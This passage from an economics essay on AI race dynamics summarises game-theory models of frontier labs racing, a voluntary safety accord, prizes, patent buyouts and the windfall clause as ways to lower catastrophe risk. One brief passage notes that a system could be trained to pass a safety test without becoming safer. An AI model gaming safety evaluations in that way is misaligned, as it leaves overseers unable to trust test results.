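Gan (2026) tries to quantify this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, each AI company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. Slower companies have more time for safety research but also spend longer running systems that could go wrong.

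A lab will accept another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle. For small numbers, a fall of one percentage point in cumulative hazard is roughly a fall of one point in the chance of catastrophe. The hurdle for a racing lab is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The terms are:

- *N* is the number of labs, which is three.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%.
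- *κ* measures how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, where *e* is here the mathematical constant 2.718. With *κ* at 0.075, a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
- *π* is the prize for winning as a share of the industry's total value at the end. If the prize is Π and each lab is also worth *B* whoever wins, *π* is Π / (Π + *NB*). With a prize of 3*B*, it is one half.

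The formula compares a lab's gains from arriving a month sooner with the hazard its speed adds. The lab gets its money earlier, which is worth *r*, and improves its odds of winning, which is worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. But it counts only one *N*th of the added hazard, because its rivals bear the rest. Multiplying the gains by *N* gives the hurdle, which is 0.75% a month for the earlier money plus 7.5% for the better odds, or 8.25% in total. If a common rule set one pace for all three labs, the hurdle would be only 0.25% a month, since the labs would count all of the hazard and none could get ahead.

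Halving the prize from 3*B* to 1.5*B*, with *κ* unchanged, reduces *π* from one half to one third. The contest part of the hurdle falls to 5%, and the whole hurdle to 5.75%. Labs would therefore accept some delays they would have refused with the larger prize. Gan also calculates the result for a prize one third of the original size, which reduces *π* to one quarter.

| Situation | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
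|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race for the full prize | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race for a third of the prize | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds every lab | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the size of the industry doesn't matter by itself. If Π and *B* both double, *π* and the race stay the same.

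Many of the numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the discount rate, the prize's share, and that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. *κ* is whatever value makes that choice rational. So the calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain labs racing that fast if they knew the risk was 75%. It does not independently show that labs race because of a prize.

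Labs that thought the risk was lower would need less reason to hurry. When Gan uses a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle that matches the same behaviour is only 1.7% a month. Below about 12%, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses are enough to explain that behaviour without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably raise the estimates. If lab leaders privately hold similar views, reducing their prize might do less than the table suggests.

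The contest's share of the added risk also depends on which change is made first. The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, or about 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the hazard from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%, or 44% in the version with a 25% risk. Order matters because a lab that counts a third of the hazard acts as though every benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning, were three times as large.

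A common rule that devotes 0.06% of computing power to capability research is close to a pause, since it lengthens the takeoff period by 51 months. Gan counts only the value of the labs, so the model leaves out most of the harm this delay would do. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save some of them. The model also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs. If the rule could delay AI by no more than a year, the labs' best choice would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

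Gan finds that labs would also slow to the common rule's pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing everything also conflicts with the usual argument for rewarding inventors, because a lab that does so gives away the head start that helps it recover its costs. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the labs and their prize exist whatever the labs publish.

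### A voluntary accord on safety

The largest American AI companies have promised some precautions, but not a slower pace. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

The accord has four layers: internal controls that monitor each company's models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord sets no penalties but leaves room for later laws.

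Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still chooses its own speed and gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits might lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would lose part of the benefit because they would feel safe enough to raise capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule, with the same share of computing power going to safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

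A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a large improvement for a voluntary agreement, if audits did lead to that much extra safety research. The model may also underestimate the effect of audits, because each lab chooses a pace at the start and sticks to it. In reality, an auditor might find a problem that persuaded a board to delay a release, although the board would know that rivals might overtake the company meanwhile.

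One lab's promise to slow down would help less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three labs voluntarily adopted the common rule's pace, its rivals would reduce capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, and that drop is about a quarter of what binding all three labs would achieve.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

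Builders may race even when they would prefer that nobody did. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts resources towards speed and makes the result more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, building artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value even for the firm that succeeds, but the firms race anyway.

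Dziuda explains the reasoning in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A firm that drops out will suffer from a rival's catastrophe as much as from its own, so it may as well try to win. Suppose whoever builds the AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise earns 10. The builder's expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while a firm that stays out while a rival builds it expects −20. Each firm would rather build the AI than let a rival build it, although all would be better off if nobody did.

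Reducing the prize from 10 to 2 would leave the winner with −18.4, which is still slightly better than letting a rival build the AI, but the advantage would fall from 8 to 1.6. If taking part cost 3, a firm would race for the larger prize but not the smaller one. Smaller rewards can therefore discourage racing without making firms more afraid of the catastrophe, which in this example is equally bad for a firm whoever builds the AI.

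Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas Gan assumes that each lab has the same computing power however many labs there are. In Gan's calibration, reducing the number of labs from three to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Both models support having fewer competitors despite their different assumptions, which makes that conclusion a little stronger, but neither includes the political danger of leaving AI to one or two companies.

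The UChicago Harris article and Gan's model differ more on what one firm can do alone. The article reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, a small reduction by one of three labs makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times *B*. With a smaller prize, they speed up. Halving the prize would slow all the labs, but it could also make it harder for one cautious lab to slow the others.

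Giving each firm more money also has mixed effects. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it always makes the AI arrive sooner, but whether it raises the risk depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because firms spend enough of them on precautions. This supports funding builders well, which can be done without promising them a fortune if they win.

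### When rivals can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor agreed to one. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said, "I would prefer that," but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask when competitors could manage to stop. In their model, a firm that stops developing its technology cannot restart, and more advanced technology earns more profit.

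If the danger is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the danger is high, a firm prefers to stop if its rival does too. Whether they stop in that case depends on how quickly each firm can observe the other and how much it trusts the other to behave rationally. With too little trust, both continue until the disaster happens.

A companion model lets firms slow down and speed up again. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, while each of two firms can advance its AI at any speed from zero to one. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays behind the safety research. A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own progress and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. If the danger is constant once AI overtakes safety research, there are three possibilities:

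- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because racing is more profitable for both.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and keeping to a safe pace can sustain themselves.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, firms can keep to a safe pace, and racing at full speed regardless no longer makes sense for them.

The limits differ because a firm loses less when both firms slow down than when it slows down alone. When both slow down, each gives up some progress but is also hurt less by its rival's progress. The middle range exists only because *β* is greater than zero, meaning one firm's progress hurts the other. In that range, both firms would usually be better off at the safe pace, but each races if it expects the other to.

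With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.9 falls between them. A flat tax would not change this, because *α* and *β* are growth rates, and profits taxed by half still grow just as fast. But a steeply progressive tax could reduce both rates. If a company that earned 100 times as much could keep only ten times as much, *α* and *β* would halve and the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. The hazard of 0.9 would then be above both, and racing would no longer be a stable outcome. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates how a progressive tax could slow a race when a flat tax would not.

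Information has very different effects in these models than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where knowing more usually makes teams less careful. The difference comes mainly from timing. Teams that choose once can respond to news of a close race only by cutting precautions. Firms that can keep adjusting may slow down because they see their rivals slowing down, and they can threaten to race if a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to maintain, since a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices. But openness doesn't always help, because faster monitoring can sometimes tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, as Fudenberg and Koh find in *Racing to Ruin*.

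AI companies adjust as they go, so the later models seem more realistic in this respect. Knowing that a competitor had slowed down would probably help rivals, while knowing only that it was close behind would probably harm them.

### Racing for power and security

People might race to build AI even if nobody promised them wealth. A founder may want to shape history or fear what a rival would do with the technology, and a government may fear losing a war. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes the common argument that if we don't build AI, "they" will, but disputes that the race has the structure people usually assume.

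Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose whether to speed up development by paying less attention to risk. The first to succeed may gain military and diplomatic advantages and new markets. The countries are more likely to speed up if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived danger. If the danger seems greater, they might still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. A cap on founders' fortunes would barely affect this choice, because a government can pursue military superiority without making its engineers trillionaires.

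The objection shows that smaller fortunes would not end the race, but they could still weaken it. If 0.5 of an enmity of 0.8 comes from wealth and 0.3 from power and security, removing the wealth motive raises the safety of a leader with a lead of 0.2 from 0.25 to 0.67. If wealth accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.8, safety rises only to about 0.29. Nobody has measured how much of real builders' motivation comes from wealth and how much from power and security, and the builders themselves may not know. Limiting fortunes would also remove part of the power motive, since an enormous fortune can buy political influence.

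Even if founders don't care about money, most of the people who pay for their computers do, so smaller expected returns would probably leave the companies with less to spend on racing. A government worried about security could replace the money, but it would then have more control over how fast they moved.

The objection that acting alone is dangerous is harder to answer. If one country reduced the rewards for AI and its companies slowed down, they might lose part of their lead over foreign rivals. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. If the lower reward reduced enmity from 0.8 to 0.6 but the lead also fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety would drop from 0.25 to about 0.17, making the race more dangerous. Smaller rewards are therefore more likely to help if rival countries adopt them too, or if the leading country is far enough ahead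 to slow down safely.

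## Prizes and buyouts instead of monopoly profits

Besides shrinking the fortunes that builders can make, a government could reward them for passing a safety test instead of for being first, and set the amount itself instead of leaving it to the market. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether prizes can replace the profits from a monopoly. Much of that argument is about who knows what an invention is worth and what it will cost.

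### Who knows what

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, built the first formal model in which inventors know more than the government. Patents suit inventions whose value and cost only the inventors know. If the government's information is good enough, prizes or research contracts do better.

Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, argue that patents can do better than prizes when firms have ideas that officials don't. A government that knew the value and cost of every project could pick the best ones and pay for them on delivery out of general taxes. A patent would then do worse, because a monopoly price works like a heavy tax on a single product. But suppose a firm thinks it can spend $20 million to develop a device worth $90 million to buyers, and no official has thought of the device. A prize would require an official to think of it first, while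 a patent system lets the firm go ahead without persuading anybody and lose its own money if it is wrong.

Prizes and contracts work better when the sponsor decides what counts as valuable, as an air force does when it orders a fighter. A contract also lets the sponsor choose how many firms take part, whereas anyone can compete for a patent or an open prize. That could be an advantage for AI, since fewer competitors are safer in most of the race models.

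The best reason for leaving the reward to the market is that outsiders can't easily judge an invention's value. This reason is weak for transformative AI, because anyone can see that it would be valuable. But AI companies know much more than governments about their costs, how close they are to finishing and how dangerous their systems might be. A government could easily name the goal and still have little idea how much to offer or whether a company had reached the goal safely.

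Gallini and Scotchmer also point out that neither patents nor simple prizes combine what different firms know. One firm might be able to make a product cheaply but doubt that anyone wants it, while another knows that people want it but can't make it cheaply. Neither firm then makes the product, though the first should. AI companies could have the same problem with information about danger. If one company's private tests show that a training method is unsafe and a rival is about to use it, a prize for finishing doesn't reward the company for warning the rival.

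### Letting the inventor choose

A government can offer prizes while keeping patents. *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (Shavell and van Ypersele, 2001) compares prizes with patents in a model where the inventor knows how much demand there will be and the government knows only the range of possible demand. A prize avoids monopoly pricing, but the government has to base it on an average, so it pays too little for the most valuable inventions and too much for the least valuable.

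Their solution is to let the inventor choose between a patent and a prize. Suppose patents on three inventions would earn $40 million, $80 million and $200 million. The government offers $40 million to any inventor who gives up the patent. The first inventor loses nothing by accepting, and so does as much research as before, while the public gets the product at cost. The other two keep their patents. The optional prize is therefore better than patents alone, as long as raising $40 million in taxes does less harm than the monopoly would have.

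The government can also base the prize on sales. An inventor has to guess demand before starting research, but an official can wait several years and count the units sold. Shavell and van Ypersele think this removes much of the inventor's information advantage. They add that a government would be less tempted to underpay inventors who could keep their patents instead.

An optional prize would attract only the AI builders who expected to earn less than it paid. If the prize were $50 billion, a company that expected to make $20 billion would take it, but one that expected $1 trillion would turn it down. The scheme would therefore leave alone the largest fortunes, which are the most likely to encourage racing. Shavell and van Ypersele also accept that inventors would race for a prize much as they race for a patent.

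### Buying a patent at auction

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a way for a government to find out what a patent is worth without trusting either the inventor or its own officials. Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, would hold an auction in which the government usually keeps the winner from getting the patent. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Firms submit sealed bids of $100 million, $90 million, $80 million and $60 million. The top bidder would pay only the second-highest bid, so no firm gains by bidding less than it thinks the patent is worth.
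2. The government estimates the patent's value from the third-highest bid. If the top bid has typically been 1.25 times the third in past auctions, the estimate is $100 million.
3. It multiplies the estimate by a fixed markup, here two, and offers the inventor $200 million.
4. The inventor takes the money or keeps the patent.
5. If the inventor sells, a lottery decides what happens next. Nine times out of ten, the government lets everyone use the invention for free. Otherwise, the top bidder has to buy the patent for $90 million.

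The lottery gives firms a reason to bid carefully, because any of them might have to buy. It also brings the government $9 million on average, so the buyout costs it an average of $191 million.

The markup reflects evidence that inventions are worth much more to society than to their owners. Kremer concluded from earlier studies that the social return on research was at least twice the private return. Ending monopoly pricing would raise that ratio to about 2.5. If a quarter of research money is spent duplicating existing products, the ratio for original research is about 3.3. Kremer cautiously assumed a ratio of two.

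The markup also helps when the inventor knows more than the bidders. Suppose the bidders know only that a patent is worth between $50 million and $150 million. Without a markup, an offer of $100 million would attract only inventors whose patents were worth less than that. Bidders would foresee this and bid less, so more inventors with valuable patents would refuse to sell, until nobody bid above $50 million. With a markup of two, bidders can safely bid $100 million, because the government then offers $200 million and every inventor sells.

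The main weakness is that the inventor could bribe firms to bid more. In the first example, every extra dollar on the third-highest bid brings the inventor another $2.50, and the top bidder has only a one-in-ten chance of having to buy the patent. Using the third-highest bid means the inventor would have to bribe three firms instead of one, and Kremer also suggests limiting the price according to sales. *Prizes and Patents Using Market Signals to Provide Incentives for Innovations* shows that, in theory, well-designed prizes can replace monopoly if inventors cannot manipulate the market's signals, but patents are necessary if they can.

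Kremer recommended starting with medicines, which many firms can manufacture and which regulators have already tested. Neither is true of a leading AI system. Only a few rivals could afford to bid, and one of them would sometimes win a second powerful system through the lottery. More often, the government would give the system to everyone, including people who wanted to misuse it. The markup would also be wrong, since a system with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe may be worth less to society than to its owner.

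Buying the AI's inventions one at a time would be safer, but they often work best in combination. Kremer gives an example that amounts to two inventions worth $10 million each alone and $100 million together. If bidders expect the government to make both free, they value each at the $90 million it adds to the other. If the government then pays twice the bids, it spends $360 million on a pair worth $200 million to society. This rewards inventors for splitting one invention into several, which an AI could do thousands of times a day. Kremer would refuse to buy such patents separately. Officials could probably do that for a few drugs, but they would need another machine to check the AI's claims.

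### Who decides and who pays

The legal scholars Daniel Hemel and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette compare patents, prizes and grants with tax credits for research. According to the summary in Ouellette's *Innovation Law Beyond IP* (2014), their framework distinguishes these policies by who decides the size of the reward, when the inventor receives it and who pays. The last row of this table extends the framework to AI companies.

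| Reward | Who decides the amount | Time of payment | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Buyers, through the market | After success | Users |
| Prize | Government | After success | Taxpayers |
| Grant | Government | Before the result | Taxpayers |
| Research tax credit | The firm, by choosing what to spend | Before the result | Taxpayers |
| Shares in an AI company | Investors | Once investors expect success | Investors at first, then customers |

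If a project needs another $1 of support and has a one-in-ten chance of success, the government can give $1 now or promise $10 for success. In a simple world the two would be equivalent, but Ouellette notes that real inventors may prefer the $1 because the $10 is distant and uncertain. A small safety laboratory might have to close while waiting for a prize, so a grant would suit it better.

Shares can pay their owners much earlier than a prize. A founder can sell stock as soon as investors believe the company will succeed, even if it later fails. A prize pays only for the result, so it removes the temptation to get rich by exaggerating how close the result is.

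In *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate*, Hemel and Ouellette (2013) find it hard to defend making patients pay for the development of life-saving drugs, but see more sense in making buyers pay for the development of luxuries. A review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell highlights their example of a cure for baldness. If the government taxes the drug's users to fund a prize, the tax prices out exactly as many people as a patent would. Within one country, nearly everyone might use transformative AI, so it would matter less whether users or taxpayers paid. But American taxpayers could reasonably object to funding a prize for a system that the whole world would use.

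### What prizes have done

The most encouraging evidence comes from English farming. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the competitions for farm machinery that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines, and the society gave 1,986 awards. It usually announced the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, for instance by harvesting a real field.

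Brunt and colleagues found that prizes attracted more entries and that inventors patented more in the categories with prizes. The prizes probably caused the extra patenting, because from 1856 to 1872 the society rotated them between types of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle, rather than choosing fields that were already busy. Inventors are unlikely to have had good ideas on the same timetable by chance, and the effects were even larger in those years. Inventors also didn't seem to have just switched from one kind of machine to another.

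Medals had a larger effect than money. On average, a cash award covered only about a third of the price of one machine, so it can hardly have paid for the research. Winners valued the society's approval as advertising, and they could also patent their machines. The prizes therefore worked by helping inventors earn money in the market rather than by replacing that income.

The Royal Society of Arts in London came closer to replacing patents with prizes, since it at first refused prizes to patented inventions. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, reports that the society eventually called its efforts "futile" and began to lobby for a better patent system. Inventors had patented their valuable ideas and sent the society their minor ones, as one would expect when the prize was optional and worth much less than a patent.

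Judges were another problem. In *Enterprise and Incentives for Innovation*, a summary of her research, Khan (2017) finds that decisions on about 30,000 awards at American industrial fairs were largely idiosyncratic. In Britain, an inventor's elite background predicted a prize better than qualifications or experience did. Khan also disputes the most famous precedent for Kremer's scheme, the French government's purchase of Louis Daguerre's photography patent in 1839. She says Daguerre never had a French patent and got his pension by lobbying.

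The agricultural society may have avoided some of these faults because it could test a plough in a field, while juries at the fairs often gave medals for workmanship or looks. The society also let inventors keep their patents. Neither case includes a prize large enough to compete with a fortune.

The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia, used much larger sums. In such a commitment, donors promise to subsidize a product that meets a set standard if poor countries want to buy it. *Prizes vs Patents*, an online guide to this research, treats the pneumococcal commitment as the modern field test of the idea.

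Five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion for the scheme, which began in 2009. A manufacturer that joined agreed to supply its vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund roughly doubled that price on the early doses. The target was 200 million doses a year, and each firm's share of the money depended on how much of that it promised to supply. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each promised 30 million at first, or 15%, so each could collect $225 million without having to beat the other.

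In a 2020 review, Kremer and two colleagues reported that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would presumably have been vaccinated without the scheme. The first two vaccines were already far along in development when the scheme began, so the scheme is better evidence that a promise can get factories built than that it can get something invented.

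### A prize for safe AI

A prize for AI builders could combine several of these features. One or more governments might promise $100 billion to each company that builds a transformative system and shows that it is safe, whether the company finishes first or third. The sum would be fixed, so no company would receive a permanent share of the world's wealth by qualifying.

The sponsor would first have to define the target. An eighteenth-century navigator could compare a measurement of longitude with the ship's true position. Safety is harder to test because it means certain things will not happen, including in situations no tester has thought of. A company could train its system to do well on the test without making it much safer, just as an inventor can bribe bidders to inflate the price of a patent. And if researchers later found that the test measured the wrong thing, a prize fixed years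 earlier would still reward it. Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, makes a related argument for markets, where prices can change with circumstances.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous system 20% of the time. A company that could take the test five times, making small changes to the system between attempts, would have a 67% chance of passing at least once if the results were independent. The sponsor would need to limit attempts or keep changing the test.

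A prize system also needs a judge who can withhold the prize. In 1877, the agricultural society offered a gold medal for a machine to bind sheaves of corn, tested the entries and gave the medal to nobody. A year later, it gave the medal to an improved machine. Withholding $100 billion from a powerful company would be much harder, particularly if many of the people qualified to judge its system had worked there. Gallini and Scotchmer describe similar difficulties with vaccine prizes, where a judge might pay for a mediocre vaccine just before a better one arrives, or invent reasons not to pay at all.

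Paying prizes in instalments would reduce the cost of a mistaken award. Shavell and van Ypersele suggest adding to rewards each year as the government learns more about an invention. A safety prize could pay $10 billion a year for ten years and stop after a serious accident. This would keep builders careful after the test, but it would also give them a reason to hide accidents. Instalments would not help with a catastrophe that left nobody to stop the payments.

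The prize would also need a payer that still honoured it once the AI existed. In 1802, South Carolina agreed to buy the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000. A year later, as Kremer recounts, the state stopped paying, sued to get its money back and had Whitney arrested. A new legislature reversed the decision in 1804. The vaccine donors avoided most of this risk because the World Bank agreed to pay on schedule even if a donor did not. The funders of an AI prize could put the money in a trust beforehand. But $100 billion might buy much less influence in an economy that AI had made ten times larger, so a builder might ask for a sum that grew with the economy, which would make the prize more like shares again.

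### Whether builders would care

A prize adds to the rewards that builders already expect from the market. This can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on who gets it. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues provides a rough check. Suppose that winning is worth $1 trillion, coming second is worth $200 billion, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and both companies would eventually pass the test.

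| Scheme | Value of winning | Value of coming second | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rewards only | $1 trillion | $200 billion | 0.25 |
| Add $500 billion for the first to finish | $1.5 trillion | $200 billion | 0.23 |
| Add $500 billion for each company that passes | $1.5 trillion | $700 billion | 0.38 |
| Add $500 billion for each and tax market gains at 90% | $600 billion | $520 billion | 1 |

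The $500 billion prize for finishing first makes the leader slightly less careful than no prize. Paying every company that passes helps, but the winner still earns more from the market. Combining these payments with the tax helps much more, because most of the reward then no longer depends on winning. The two companies would receive $1 trillion between them, about 1% of a year's output in a $100 trillion economy.

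If the sponsor splits a fixed pot among everyone who passes, each new finisher reduces the others' shares, so a company gains by keeping safety discoveries to itself. Paying each company that passes a fixed amount removes that incentive, but the sponsor can't know the total cost in advance. If it limits the number of winners to control the cost, companies will race to pass before the places run out.

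More prizes may also attract more competitors. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team bears the cost of its research whether or not it wins. When the winner takes everything, only the few strongest teams enter. The possibility of an intermediate prize, for a valuable result short of general AI, makes somebody more likely to reach general AI. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that this makes public control more urgent.

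A consolation prize could draw more teams into the race. A team with a one-in-twenty chance of winning $100 billion would win $5 billion on average, so it will stay out if the research costs $6 billion. If it could also count on $2 billion for an intermediate result, it would join. A safety prize for every finisher could bring in weak teams in the same way, which is a reason to pay only for meeting a demanding standard and not for milestones on the way to more powerful AI.

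Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI and using public procurement, in which a government buys the AI it wants on terms it sets. They argue that this would lower the payoff from the race, raise the amount of research needed to compete and encourage teams to cooperate. A large public buyer could discourage companies from cutting corners by refusing to deal with those that do, but only if they needed its business. The tax matters because without it they might ignore the government's offer. The $10 million that the X-Prize Foundation awarded for private spaceflight in 2004 is a tiny fraction of what Anthropic's co-founders already hold in stock.

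Still, a safety prize only has to exceed what a builder loses by being careful, which may be much less than the fortune it hopes to make. If six months of extra testing would cost a company $30 billion in profit, a $40 billion prize could persuade it to do the tests, even with $1 trillion at stake. But if the delay also lowers its chance of finishing first from 40% to 30%, and finishing first is worth $800 billion more than finishing second, the delay costs another $80 billion. The prize would then have to exceed $110 billion.

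## Sharing the winner's gains to weaken the race

A safety prize has to be very large when finishing first is worth far more than finishing second. AI companies could shrink that difference by agreeing, before anyone knows who will win, that the winner will give away much of its gain. The best-known plan of this kind is the windfall clause, a promise to donate part of any enormous profits.

### How the clause works

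O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to this effect. What a company owes depends on its pre-tax profits for the year as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. The suggested rates work like income tax brackets:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
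|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Annual profits count as a windfall once they reach about 1% of world output, or $1 trillion in a $100 trillion economy. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, 1% of the next $900 billion ($9 billion) and 20% of the last $1 trillion ($200 billion), for a total of $209 billion, or about 10% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket. The 1% rate is meant to get signatories used to paying and to make it harder for them to claim later that they never meant to be bound.

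The report leaves open who should get the money, but sketches three possibilities. A panel of experts could give grants to the projects that do the most good per dollar. A trust could hold the money for everyone alive, in equal shares. Or a group of specialist teams could use AI to work on problems such as disease and poverty.

O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign early because the promise is cheap when a windfall is still unlikely. In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, those payments cost about $650 million. In return, the company might immediately find it easier to attract customers and researchers, and governments might be less inclined to seize it or tax it heavily.

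The bargain gets worse as success gets closer, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive. If the same company had a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $170 billion.

### The clause in the race model

The proposal was mainly a response to inequality and unemployment. Bova and colleagues asked whether it would also make builders more careful, by adding it to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. They describe a clause with two numbers. The pledge, *τ*, is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, *e_wc*, is how bad a company finds the donations, on a scale where its own success is 0 and disaster is 1. The clause multiplies ordinary enmity by

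(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τ* × *e_wc*)

In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.2 and enmity was 0.8, so winning was worth 1, losing was worth 0.2 and the leader's safety was 0.25. If the winner gives away half of the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, the winner keeps 0.5 and values the donations at 0.4, for a total of 0.9. The loser values what the winner keeps at 0.1 and the donations at 0.4, for a total of 0.5. Losing is now worth about 56% as much as winning, so enmity falls to 0.44 and the leader's safety rises to 0.45.

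| Share pledged | Enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 79% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

All of this improvement comes from spending money on something the loser also values. If companies thought the donations were as bad as a disaster, the formula would give a factor of one, and the clause would slow the race no more than a flat tax does. Low donation enmity is a strong assumption to make about a rival. If the $209 billion were divided equally among everyone, the losing company's founder would get about $26 a year, so the founder would have to care a good deal about other people to find the donations consoling. Nobody has measured donation enmity among real builders, and the 0.2 here is only an illustration.

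The size of the pledge also matters. At the rates O'Keefe and colleagues suggested, a company earning 2% of world output would give away about 10% of its earnings, which would raise the leader's safety only from 0.25 to 0.27. A company earning 10% of world output would give away 18%, raising safety to 0.29. Pledges at those rates could pay for a great deal of poverty relief but would hardly change the race.

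The model may be too pessimistic because it assumes the loser's 0.2 reflects how much the loser values the winner's fortune, which shrinks as the winner gives more away. But a company that comes second may have a decent business of its own that is too small for the clause to apply to. Suppose winning is worth $1 trillion, coming second is worth $200 billion, and the winner donates half. Even if neither company cares about the donations, winning is now worth $500 billion, so enmity falls to 0.6 and safety rises to 0.33. If both value each donated dollar at 80 cents, safety rises to 0.6.

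### When companies gain by joining

In the table, the leader does better with the clause even though it gives up most of the prize, because it is much less likely to end in a disaster. Bova and colleagues found that when a leader can gain from a clause at all, it prefers the smallest pledge that makes it completely safe, here 79%. Such a clause exists if donation enmity is no higher than 1 / (1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without it. With *s* at 0.25, the limit is 0.8.

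A leader who is already far enough ahead to be completely safe has nothing to gain from pledging to share the prize, and would refuse. Companies that don't yet know who is ahead are easier to persuade, at least in a dangerous race. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.8. Each of two companies can then expect a payoff of only 0.125. If both pledged the whole prize, the race would be completely safe, and both would gain as long as donation enmity was below 0.875. With five companies, that limit rises to about 0.96.

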